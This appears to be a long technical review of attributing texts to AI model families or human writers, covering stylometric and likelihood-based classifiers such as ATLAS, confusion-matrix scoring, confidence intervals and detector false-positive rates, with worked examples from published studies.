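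Modarres and colleagues report lower accuracy on paraphrased text than Sun and colleagues, whose classifier still reached 91.4%. Sun and colleagues had only five candidates, but they also fine-tuned the embedding network on 10,000 answers per model. Modarres and colleagues used a frozen network and about 640 training answers per model. Their lower accuracy therefore shows only how much evidence their classifier could still use after paraphrasing, and can't establish how much paraphrasing destroyed.

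Text length matters most when the obvious clues are gone. On paraphrased and stripped answers, accuracy was about 22% with the first 50 words, about 27% with the last 50, and about 50% with the full answer. Stock openings help identify the source of unaltered text, but paraphrasing may make them much less useful.

### Probabilities from another language model

A language model can also measure how predictable a text is, for example how probable "safe" was after "Overall, the new bridge is". An analyst can use each token's probability as a feature. The measuring model, or proxy, is usually not one of the candidates, since outsiders can't run models such as Claude or Gemini on their own machines.

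The simplest summary is the mean log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probabilities. If a proxy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the mean log-likelihood is −1.04. Reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 2.8, the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity can be useful alongside other measures. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) tested classifiers on Walt Whitman's writing and imitations of it by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A classifier using eight style measures, including perplexity, reached 96.0%, while one using TF-IDF features reached 89.4%. Lexical features are therefore not always the best choice, even though they did best in the eight-family experiment.

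Perplexity is an average, so two sources can have the same perplexity even if they use different words, or if one is steadily predictable while the other alternates between obvious and surprising choices. Some methods therefore keep more detail. GPT-who measures how evenly surprise is spread through a text, and Sniffer compares the probabilities that four proxy models assign to each word.

### How ATLAS works

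Ko and colleagues extended the use of probabilities with ATLAS (Authorship Tracing via Likelihood-based Attribution of Sources). ATLAS has an adapted language model for each candidate family and compares how well these models predict the text, instead of measuring every text with the same proxies.

All the adapted models start from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model whose weights stay fixed. Each family gets a learned marker at the start of the text and a small set of extra weights that change the model's predictions. Some of the extra weights are shared between families, and the rest are specific to one family. The additions total about 25 million trainable parameters, or 0.33% of the model.

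During training, the program uses each text's label to select the matching additions, then adjusts them to make the tokens in that text more probable. Each version learns to predict the texts of one family, such as GPT or Claude. Training never directly rewards the system for naming the right family.

Ko and colleagues chose this indirect approach because an ordinary classifier can succeed by finding a single giveaway, such as a favourite opening, and ignoring the rest of the text. A model that has to predict every token must learn more about how a family writes. They expected this to make ATLAS more reliable on unfamiliar texts, where a giveaway may be missing.

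To attribute a new text, the program runs it through every adapted model and records the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The family with the highest mean log-likelihood is not always the right one, because one very improbable token can outweigh many small differences that favour the right family.

ATLAS limits that effect by comparing the families one token at a time. Let pₖ be the probability of a token under family k's model and pⱼ its probability under another family's. The score of family k for that token is:

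rₖ = the product, over every other family j, of min(pₖ ÷ pⱼ, 1)^(1/T)

If family k gives the token a higher probability than family j does, the ratio is above 1 and the formula clips it to 1, so the size of the margin does not affect the score. If family k gives the token a lower probability, the ratio stays below 1 and reduces the score. The temperature T controls the size of the reduction and is separate from the temperature a chatbot uses when it writes.

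The following example has two families, four tokens and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | Clipped score for A | Clipped score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Family A predicts three of the four tokens better, but B has the higher mean log-likelihood (−2.13, against −2.83 for A), so that method attributes the text to B. This happens because B gives the fourth token a probability 100 times higher than A does. With clipping, that token can lower A's average by at most a quarter, and A scores higher, with 0.75 to B's 0.67.

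The full method averages the scores at temperatures of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Higher temperatures bring all the ratios closer to 1 but shrink the many small differences more than the one extreme difference, so the result of a two-family comparison moves towards that of the mean log-likelihood. On these four tokens, the full method picks B by 0.83 to 0.81. A fifth token with probabilities of 0.20 under A and 0.10 under B would reverse this, giving A 0.85 and B 0.81, while the mean log-likelihood would still favour B. The full method gives an extreme token some influence, but less than the mean log-likelihood does.

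Whether clipping is right depends on why the token is so improbable. A strange name or an unusual quotation should have little influence. But if family A almost never uses an expression, its appearance is good evidence against A, and clipping discards some of that evidence. On familiar texts, versions of ATLAS with and without clipping differed by less than 0.7 points in tests with 10,000 training texts per family. Clipping helped mainly when the model versions changed.

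### Different methods on the same texts

MAABench allows a direct comparison of these methods. Its ordinary test uses model versions and kinds of writing that were also in the training data. Random guessing among the five families gives 20% accuracy.

| Method | What the classifier uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | One score from a proxy model | 44.4% |
| Binoculars | One score from two proxy models | 45.6% |
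| GPT-who | Several measures of surprise from one proxy | 58.6% |
| StatEnsemble | Eight measures from two proxies | 74.4% |
| Sniffer | Word-by-word comparisons of four proxies | 76.0% |
| Four fine-tuned encoders | Embeddings trained for attribution | 99.5–99.6% |
| ATLAS | Token probabilities from one adapted model per family | 99.7% |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were originally designed to separate human from machine text. Ko and colleagues trained a classifier on each tool's score to choose among the five families. A single score can only place texts along a line, so families whose scores overlap will look alike to the classifier, even if their vocabulary and sentence structure are quite different.

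Adding measures from the proxies raises accuracy to as much as 76%, but training the network itself helps much more. All four encoders use the same underlying embedding network, and one follows the method of Sun and colleagues. The weaker methods compress token probabilities into a few general measures from proxies never trained on the candidate families. ATLAS also relies on token probabilities, so their use alone doesn't explain why the other methods are weaker.

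On 9,985 test texts, ATLAS was 99.72% accurate and the best encoder was 99.58% accurate, which correspond to about 28 and 42 errors. This small difference gives little reason to choose one over the other for familiar texts, and a researcher may care more about how much training data a method needs or whether its answers can be explained. ATLAS loses only about one percentage point of accuracy under these conditions when trained on 1,000 texts per family instead of about 30,000. TF-IDF with logistic regression may be less accurate, but it needs much less computing power, and a researcher can inspect the phrases behind its decisions.

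Every method in the table was tested on the same texts from the same five families. If Binoculars confuses two families that ATLAS separates, the confusion comes from the features and the classifier, and isn't evidence that the two families write almost identically.

Even the ranking of sources by how easily they are recognised can change with the method. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) collected analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large wrote of political statements. Claude first received the texts with the four candidate names but no examples, and recognised 96.9% of Gemini's texts but only 43.6% of Mistral's.

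Dietrich also fine-tuned T5, a much smaller language model, to attribute the analyses. On statements absent from training, T5 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 for Mistral, and its lowest score was 0.945, for Gemini. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because T5 could also answer "unknown", as it did in most of its errors on Gemini's texts. But Mistral's style was clearly recognisable, despite its low recall in the first test.

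Claude's average F1 across the four sources also rose, from 0.705 to 0.996, when Dietrich included 40 labelled texts in the prompt. Llama 3.3 reached only 0.387, also with 40 labelled texts. A researcher should therefore try to separate two sources with a different kind of classifier and enough training examples before trying to explain why they write alike. If a fine-tuned encoder can separate them easily, there may be no similarity to explain.

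## Scoring each source from the confusion matrix

The table below is an invented confusion matrix for human writers and three model families, A, B and C. Each source supplied 100 texts, and the classifier had to assign every text to one of the four sources.

| True source | Assigned to humans | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
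| Family A | 1 | 92 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| Family B | 2 | 5 | 62 | 31 | 100 |
| Family C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 102 | 100 | 73 | 125 | 400 |

The row totals are equal because the researcher chose 100 texts from each source. The column totals depend on the classifier, which labeled 125 texts "C" and 73 "B".

### The formulas

The correct answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is (96 + 92 + 62 + 88) ÷ 400, or 84.5%.

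The other scores apply to one source at a time. Recall is the source's diagonal count divided by its row total, precision is the same count divided by its column total, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than a plain average would.

| Source | Recall | Precision | F1 |
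|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96 ÷ 100 = 0.96 | 96 ÷ 102 = 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Family A | 92 ÷ 100 = 0.92 | 92 ÷ 100 = 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Family B | 62 ÷ 100 = 0.62 | 62 ÷ 73 = 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Family C | 88 ÷ 100 = 0.88 | 88 ÷ 125 = 0.70 | 0.78 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the four F1 scores, about 0.84.

C has higher recall than B, but the classifier is wrong 30% of the time when it answers "C" and only 15% of the time when it answers "B". For a single text, the answer "B" is therefore more reliable, at least when the sources are equally common, as they are in this test.

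Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations, as Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. Some average the F1 scores, as above. Others average precision and recall over the sources and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) does. On the invented matrix the second method gives 0.849 instead of 0.842, but the gap can be as large as 0.5. Suppose one of two sources has perfect precision and almost no recall, while the other has the reverse. Both F1 scores are near 0, so their average is too, but average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, and so is their harmonic mean. The second method therefore gives a classifier with lopsided errors a higher score than the first does, and the choice of formula can change which of two classifiers scores higher.

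Macro scores count every source equally, however few texts it has. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example in which a classifier gets only half the cases in one small class right. Its accuracy across all 100 cases is 80%, but its macro recall is 74.4%.

When every source has the same number of test texts, macro recall equals accuracy, so readers can check a published result by comparing the two. In their six-chatbot study, Zaitsu and colleagues used 50 texts per source. For pairs of part-of-speech tags, they report an accuracy of 0.973 but a macro recall of 0.968. The six recalls in their table average 0.973, while the five for sources other than ChatGPT average 0.968, so the published macro scores probably leave ChatGPT out. The difference is tiny, and readers can trace it only because the paper reports recall for each source.

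### Why confusion can run one way

The classifier assigned 31 of B's texts to C but only six of C's texts to B. These counts can differ even though resemblance is mutual, because confusion also depends on how widely each source's texts vary and on where the classifier places the boundary between the two sources.

Suppose a classifier counts only commas, and texts from B and C both average 50 commas per thousand words, but B's counts have three times the spread. The best strategy is to answer "C" for counts close to 50 and "B" for anything further out. If both sources' counts follow a bell curve, this strategy mislabels about 40% of B's texts as C, but only about 12% of C's as B.

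The line can also be in the wrong place because the texts have changed since training. When Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on later model versions, it assigned 32.5% of the Gemini texts and 13.7% of the GPT texts to Claude, yet still correctly labelled more than 92% of Claude's own. Claude's high recall makes it look easy to identify, because recall doesn't count other families' texts that were labelled "Claude". All five families supplied equal numbers of texts, so for every 100 Claude texts, about 46 from Gemini and GPT were also labelled "Claude", and Claude's precision can't have been higher than 68%. When the later versions also wrote unfamiliar kinds of text, the two shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%, which lowers the maximum precision to 57%.

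A classifier may wrongly attribute texts from several other sources to a source with an average style. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, ranked thousands of human authors by how closely their embeddings matched those of texts by an unknown writer. Authors near the centre of all the embeddings tended to rank higher for texts they hadn't written. In the worst case, one Reddit user appeared in the top ten 39 times as often as random ranking would produce. Central authors were also generally harder to identify as the writers of their own texts, so a central position can lower recall as well as precision. A model family that writes like the average of its rivals could have the same problem, although the study covered only people.

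### One difficult neighbour, two low scores

The 31 texts by B that the classifier attributed to C count twice, once against B's recall and once against C's precision. If the classifier had got them right, B's F1 would rise from 0.72 to 0.91 and C's from 0.78 to 0.91, with no change in how it classified C's own texts. A low F1 for C is therefore poor evidence that C's writing is indistinct. C's column in the confusion matrix shows whose texts were attributed to C.

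The four pretrained-only models that Sun and colleagues compared are a real example. They trained a four-way classifier and a separate classifier for each pair of models.

| Pretrained models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 98.3% |
| Llama and Mistral | 96.3% |
| Gemma and Qwen | 98.3% |
| Gemma and Mistral | 98.4% |
| Qwen and Mistral | 95.7% |
| Llama and Qwen | 81.7% |
| All four | 87.3% |

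The Llama–Qwen classifier got 18.3% of its texts wrong. Those two models supply half the texts in the four-way test, so the same confusion there would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points. The four-way classifier got 12.7% of its texts wrong, so confusion between Llama and Qwen probably accounts for most of its errors. The other five pairs are much easier to separate than the overall accuracy of about 87% suggests, and Llama–Qwen is harder, so describing these models as "87% distinguishable" would be misleading.

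### What happens when the list gets longer

Most classifiers give each candidate source a score and pick the source with the highest. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, analyse the case where each source's score depends only on that source's training texts. Adding a source can then turn a right answer into a wrong one, if the new source outscores the true one. It can't correct a wrong answer, because the source that outscored the true one is still on the list. Recall for the existing sources must therefore stay the same or fall.

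Suppose the researcher had first tested the invented classifier without family B. If it had correctly labeled the six C texts that it later labeled B, and its other answers had stayed the same, C would have had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of about 0.90 or higher. Adding B lowers C's recall to 0.88 and its precision to 0.70, although C's texts are the same.

The size of the effect follows from a simple formula. For a given text, let u be the probability that a randomly chosen rival scores lower than the true source. With k candidates there are k − 1 rivals, so

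expected accuracy = the average of u^(k − 1) over all texts

If u were 0.97 for every text, accuracy would be 97% with two candidates, 89% with five and 56% with twenty. Real texts differ in difficulty, and accuracy falls more slowly when a few hard texts cause most of the errors. In Sun and colleagues' work, accuracy averages 99.0% across the ten pairs of chat models. If all texts were equally difficult, the formula would predict 96.0% for all five models together, but their classifier reached 97.1%.

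The comparison is only rough, because the formula assumes that scores are independent and that the candidates are a random sample of possible sources. Neural networks and logistic regression learn all their labels together, so adding a new source can occasionally improve the score of an old one. Model families also aren't a random sample, and a new family that resembles an existing one will mostly lower that family's score, not the others'. *DNA* (2026), which attributes AI-generated images, reports uneven losses of this kind. As the list grew to six families of image generator, accuracy for two early Stable Diffusion families fell by at most 1.1% and stayed above 97%, while the lowest accuracy for any of the six was above 88%.

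A longer list of sources also leaves less training data for each one if the collection stays the same size. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) analyses this situation and finds that classification error grows as a power of the number of classes.

Random guessing also becomes less accurate as the list of candidate authors grows, which can by itself cause a large drop in accuracy. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to pick the author of a blog post from a list of labels, without telling them anything about how the authors wrote. The best model, Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three authors and 8.0% with fifteen. With ten posts per author, that is 13 correct answers out of 30 and 12 out of 150. Random guessing would get about ten right in both cases. Gemma was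 hardly better than chance even with three authors, so its accuracy fell mainly because a random guess was less likely to be right.

Accuracy figures from two tests are comparable only alongside their guessing rates. Using all their features and a small neural network, Modarres and colleagues reached 82.0% accuracy on eight families, where chance is 12.5%, and 62.1% on a pair of Llama models, where chance is 50%. The classifier covered 79% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy on the eight families but only 24% on the pair, a much wider gap than the one between the raw accuracies.

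### Merging two sources

If the researcher gives B and C a single label, the 37 texts that the classifier confused between them count as correct. The merged class has 62 + 31 + 6 + 88 = 187 correct answers out of 200. Accuracy rises to (96 + 92 + 187) ÷ 400, or 93.75%, and macro F1 rises from 0.84 to 0.94. As with the Copilot and ChatGPT labels, the scores rise because the task is easier. Even a program that always answered "B or C" would now be right half the time.

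Merging sources makes sense when nobody needs to tell them apart. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), which attributes book-length texts, includes a test on models missing from the training data. An answer in that test counts as correct if it is a model from the same family, such as GPT-5.1 for a text by GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 itself isn't one of the possible answers.

Researchers who merge the most confused pair of labels after seeing the errors risk overstating their results, because merging labels can never lower accuracy. It is safer to choose the groups in advance and report the scores before and after merging.

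### How much a score could move by chance

Recall measured on 50 texts estimates the classifier's recall on many more texts of the same kind. Another 50 would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the long-run recall, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

The textbook interval works badly for attribution because it shrinks to zero width when every answer is right, as if 50 correct answers proved that the classifier never made mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If p is the observed share of correct answers and n is the number of texts, its two ends are

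[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Zaitsu and colleagues used function words to train a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. It correctly identified 46 of 50 texts from Gemini and all 50 from ChatGPT. The Wilson intervals overlap, running from 0.81 to 0.97 for Gemini and from 0.93 to 1.00 for ChatGPT.

Overlap doesn't prove that two sources are equally easy to recognise, and comparing them directly is a more sensitive test. Four of these 100 texts were misattributed. If the two sources were equally easy to recognise, all four would come from the same source about 12% of the time. That is too often to rule out chance, particularly when the reader has chosen a high score and a low one from six.

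In the invented matrix, by contrast, the interval for recall is 0.52 to 0.71 for B and 0.80 to 0.93 for C. The random choice of test texts is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

More texts narrow the interval, but slowly. A recall of 90% has an interval of 79% to 96% with 50 texts and 87% to 92% with 500. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. Ten answers to one prompt tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated texts, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

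### One Claude essay out of eight

A small test can easily make a source seem hard to identify, as an early comparison of five chatbots shows. In *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (January 2025), Najjar, Ashqar and colleagues tried to distinguish student essays from essays by ChatGPT, Llama, Google Bard, Claude and Perplexity. They had 300 student essays and 60 from each chatbot, all on car-free cities or the United States Electoral College, and held out 20% of them (120 essays) for testing.

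One of Najjar and colleagues' classifiers was a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word. Its recall was 12.5% for Claude and 62.5% for Llama. They concluded that the network confused Claude with humans, ChatGPT and Bard, and that Llama was difficult to tell from humans, ChatGPT and Perplexity.

This confusion matrix gives only percentages, but we can work out the number of essays behind them. The recalls for Claude and Llama are both multiples of one eighth, so each source probably had eight or 16 test essays. The network's overall accuracy was 88%, which means 14 or 15 errors among the 120 essays. If Claude had 16 essays, the network got 14 of them wrong, and Llama's errors would bring the total to at least 17. Claude must therefore have had eight essays, of which the network recognised one. For Llama, five out of eight is by far the most likely count, because 16 essays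 would be hard to reconcile with the study's reported average recall of 72%.

One correct answer out of eight gives an interval of about 2% to 47%, and five out of eight gives 31% to 86%. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't even show that Claude was harder to recognise than Llama. Each of the three labels confused with Llama probably represents one essay.

The other classifiers' results suggest that the network was the main problem. A random forest was 97% accurate on the same task, so it made no more than four errors across all six sources, and Zaitsu and colleagues note that it recognised every Llama essay. The network had only about 50 essays per chatbot to learn from. Najjar and colleagues had also removed punctuation and many common words from the texts, although stylometry relies partly on both.

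The overall accuracy hid much of this weakness because students wrote about half of the collection and all the classifiers recognised every student essay. The network therefore had an accuracy of 88% but an average recall of 72%.

### What to publish

A matrix of raw counts lets readers recalculate every score in this section and catch mistakes. In their abstract, Najjar and colleagues report 98.5% accuracy in distinguishing human from machine text, but their table of counts shows 66 human and 51 chatbot essays classified correctly out of 120, which is 97.5%. The journal article *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution*, published in September 2025, contains the same two figures.

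If the matrix is too large to show counts in every cell, row percentages are enough as long as the table also includes row totals. Without those totals, readers can't tell how large the test was, and they can't calculate precision when sources have unequal numbers of texts. Printing the column totals as well makes it easy to spot an overused answer, such as "C" in the invented matrix.

*One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) is a good example to follow for a large test. It identifies 51 language models from sequences of whole numbers that they write on request. In its confusion matrix, colour shows each cell's share of its row, and the error cells contain the number of wrong answers, so all 55 errors among the 756 answers are visible. A separate chart lists every pair of models in which one was mistaken for the other, with the direction of the mistake.

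Each recall and precision should have an interval beside it, but the interval reflects only chance in which texts were chosen for testing. The results can also change with the random division into training and test sets, or with the random numbers from which a neural network starts learning. Researchers should therefore train and test several times and report how much each source's score varies. *SAFE* (2025), which links AI-written sentences to their reference documents, used 30 different splits and reported the median accuracy and the range of the middle half of the runs, along with an average confusion matrix. Calculating one interval from the combined counts of all 30 runs would be a mistake, because the same texts appear repeatedly. Ko and colleagues' confusion matrices come from a single run, so the exact share of Gemini texts assigned to Claude could differ in another.

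Finally, a report should include the result for each pair of sources. Two cells in the matrix show how often each source in a pair is mistaken for the other when all candidates are available. A separate classifier for the pair shows how well the two can be told apart on their own. Sun and colleagues trained such classifiers for four sizes of the same Qwen model, which their four-way classifier identified with 59.8% accuracy. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were hard to tell apart, with 63.1% accuracy where guessing gives 50%, but accuracy rose to 85.5% for the 14-billion and 72-billion models.

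## Checking the human class: usually the easiest, sometimes not

When a test includes human writers, the human class often has one of the highest recalls. All of Najjar and colleagues' classifiers recognised every student essay, even the neural network that recognised only one in eight Claude essays. In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025), human texts were among the easiest to attribute, while the classifiers struggled with Llama 2 and Vicuna, a model made by training Llama further.

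The human class is usually the easiest to identify, even though it mixes many writers while a model behaves more like a single author. Human readers, however, were poor at spotting machine-written comments in Zaitsu and colleagues' 2025 survey.

### Why a varied class can be easy to recognise

A source can vary widely and still be easy to recognise if the other sources differ enough from it. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT the same essay question and measured the vocabulary of the answers. One of their scores rises when a writer repeats a word within 20 words.

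| Writers | Average repetition score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People (eight groups) | 16.1–16.8 | 3.2–5.0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 4.8 | 1.1 |

The human scores are roughly three to four times as spread out as those of any ChatGPT version. But every human group's average is at least seven points higher than every version's, while the four versions' averages are within four points of one another. Using this score and three others, a classifier correctly labeled 70 of 72 essays (97.2%) as human or ChatGPT. It identified the right version for only 15 of the 24 ChatGPT essays (62.5%, compared with 25% by guessing).

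These machine essays all came from OpenAI's models, but other developers' models seem to share habits too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes "stylistic attractors", patterns that most models drift towards, and attributes them to similar training data and a common architecture. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared the embeddings of answers from 18 models. Two answers to the same prompt were on average 0.10 apart if one model wrote both and 0.18 apart if different models did, while random pairs were 0.90 apart. But much of the similarity comes from the shared prompt, and the comparison included no human answers.

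*Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far apart human and machine texts were on a scale from 0 to 2. On average, two machine texts were 0.30 apart, two human texts 0.47, and a human and a machine text 1.60. Training the embedding network to push unlike texts apart may have increased the last distance. In a second collection, which included texts altered to fool detectors, human texts were on average closer to machine texts (0.79) than to each other (0.87).

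Stories show the same pattern in their plots. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) showed readers a human-written story and two others from the same prompt, one by another person and one by a model. In 73% of judgements, readers found the model's story closer to the first, though this part of the study had only 11 sets of stories. Although plot differs from style, the result suggests why matching a text to its nearest neighbour can be a poor way to recognise human writing.

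A classifier can instead learn the compact region that machine texts occupy and label everything outside it "human". Zeng and colleagues built detectors this way. On the first collection, their method ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one 98.3% of the time. Such a classifier mislabels machine texts that fall outside the region and human texts that fall inside it.

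### Pooling and splitting the human writers

*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used two human classes and one machine class. The student class had 691 data analysis reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University, all written before 2023. The expert class had 278 articles from statistics journals and a magazine. The machine class had 4,908 texts written by GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

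The classifier used the rates of 66 grammatical and stylistic features, such as first-person pronouns and nouns formed from verbs. It was right for 99.46% of the 1,470 test texts. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

| True source | Assigned to students | Assigned to experts | Assigned to models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 165 | 5 | 0 | 170 |
| Experts | 0 | 72 | 1 | 73 |
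| Models | 0 | 2 | 1,225 | 1,227 |

Always answering "model" would have been right 83% of the time, so average recall, 98.5%, is a more useful figure.

The method, linear discriminant analysis, looks for combinations of features that best separate the classes. The first combination mainly separated the models from both human groups and accounted for 95.6% of the variation that the analysis captured. The second, which set the experts apart, accounted for only 4.4%. This fits the idea that models share habits that people lack. But the models had continued research articles from many fields, while both human groups wrote about statistics, so some of the separation may come from subject and genre.

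Splitting the human class worked much less well for Kendro and colleagues. With a single human label, their classifier recognised 45 of 46 human essays. When they divided the writers into eight groups by education and by whether English was their first language, and kept the four ChatGPT versions separate, it put only one of 45 human essays in the right group, compared with 23 of 27 ChatGPT essays. Those counts give an overall accuracy of 33%, although the paper reports 29.2%.

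Human recall thus fell from 98% to 2%, presumably because the classifier mixed up the human groups. The groups' vocabulary scores were almost identical, so it had nothing to separate them by. Colando and colleagues' students and experts, by contrast, wrote different kinds of document for different readers. Low recall for one human group is therefore worrying only if the classifier attributes that group's texts to a model. If it attributes them to another human group, the labels may draw finer distinctions than the features can detect.

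### When a model's text passes for human

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested models on a task that should make their output look as human as possible. The researchers chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style varied little between reviews and took six reviews by each. They gave three reviews at a time to six models (two versions of GPT-5.2 and one model each from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok families) and asked for a new review by the same person about another kind of product.

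One prompt told the model only to learn the writer's style. A longer one listed things to imitate, including sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and forbade copying. With two sets of examples and two prompts per reviewer, each model wrote 400 reviews of about 700 words each.

Most of the imitations failed. Gupta and Ishihara measured them with an embedding network trained to recognise authors, and counted an imitation as a success if it was close enough to the examples to pass as the same person's work. Gemini succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude 2.5%, Grok 1.5%, and the other three models 0%.

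The researchers then trained a random forest to choose among the six models and the human reviewers. They kept all of each reviewer's texts in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy was about 87% whether the classifier used word counts, TF-IDF weights or the embeddings.

The classifier correctly labelled over 95% of human reviews but under 74% of Gemini's, the lowest recall of the seven. When it mislabelled a Gemini review, it most often chose "human", though it rarely labelled a human review "Gemini". Labelling Gemini's reviews as human lowers the precision of the human label, which recall doesn't measure. For example, if the classifier labelled 570 human reviews correctly and 60 of Gemini's 400 reviews as human, about one in ten of its "human" labels would be wrong.

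Gupta and Ishihara checked for copying and found it was a simpler explanation for Gemini's humanlike reviews than the model having learned to write like a person. The table shows how many sentences in each model's reviews exactly matched one in the examples it had received.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt that forbade copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 | 690 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 2 |
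| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 3 |

People repeat themselves too, so the researchers also compared three reviews by each person with that person's other three. They found 58 exact matches, about one for every five reviews. Gemini's reviews, 200 per prompt, contained between three and four matches each.

Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. One reviewer regretted not thinking of a brand "before I had bought the Proctor-Silex". Gemini changed this to "before I had bought the off-brand torture device" and kept the rest of the sentence.

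Gemini's reviews therefore contained a lot of human writing, so the confusion is poor evidence that Gemini had learned human style. Copying would also explain why the errors mostly went in one direction, since Gemini copied from the reviewers and not the reverse. However, Gupta and Ishihara didn't rerun the classifier without the copied sentences, so it's still unknown how much of the confusion copying caused.

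The choice of reviewers also matters. For five of the six models, including Gemini, imitations were closer when the reviewer's style was more consistent, so a test with ordinary reviewers might have produced fewer successful imitations.

The classifier may also have relied on typography. Six contractions, including "I've" and "don't", each appear twice among the 20 most important features in the word-count test, most likely because the software treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If the reviewers typed one kind and some models' output contained the other, the classifier could have recognised people partly by their apostrophes. Converting all apostrophes to one form before training would remove this clue.

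### When people's texts pass for machine text

Most of the evidence on the opposite error comes from detectors, which only have to choose between "human" and "machine". Their false-positive rate is the share of human texts they label "machine", so a rate of 5% means a human recall of 95%.

Light editing by a language model can make detectors much more likely to flag human text as AI-written. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), the detector GLTR flagged 6.8% of unedited human texts but 40.9% of texts to which GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes. After similar edits by an older Llama model, the commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of texts, respectively. Companies may have improved these detectors since early 2025.

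Whether such answers are errors depends on how the edited text is labelled, because it is partly the model's work. *SnapJudge* (2026) therefore has a third class for human writing that a model has polished. Detectors can also apply such a label wrongly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but their false-positive rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" as a sign of AI use.

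Machine-edited text can also get into the human class unnoticed. Colando and colleagues found that student reports from 2024 and 2025 were closer to the models' style than their early reports were, especially in introductions and conclusions. The verb "underscore" never appeared in the early reports but appeared 35 times in the later ones. The change is most likely due to students using chatbots. A classifier trained on the later reports as "human" could learn some of the chatbots' habits as signs of human writing.

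Short texts cause trouble for a statistical reason. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text and flag the text if the average passes a threshold. An average over a few tokens varies more than one over many, so more short human texts pass a threshold chosen for long ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the false-positive rate at n tokens:

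1 − Φ(z√(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length for which the researcher chose the threshold, z is the threshold's distance from the human average in standard deviations at that length, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. If the rate is 5% at 200 tokens, z is 1.64, and the formula predicts rates of 21% at 50 tokens and 36% at 10. The measured rates for the detector Binoculars were 16.7% and 29.4%.

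The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. This isn't true of mean log-likelihood, which is lower in short texts because a language model has little context for predicting the words. Short texts therefore look less machine-like, and the false-positive rate at 10 tokens fell to 1.0%.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length kept Binoculars' average false-positive rate at 5%, but the detector then caught only 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. Training on shorter examples can also reduce false positives. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a detector for Kazakh wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts, but 13.2% after its training texts were matched for length.

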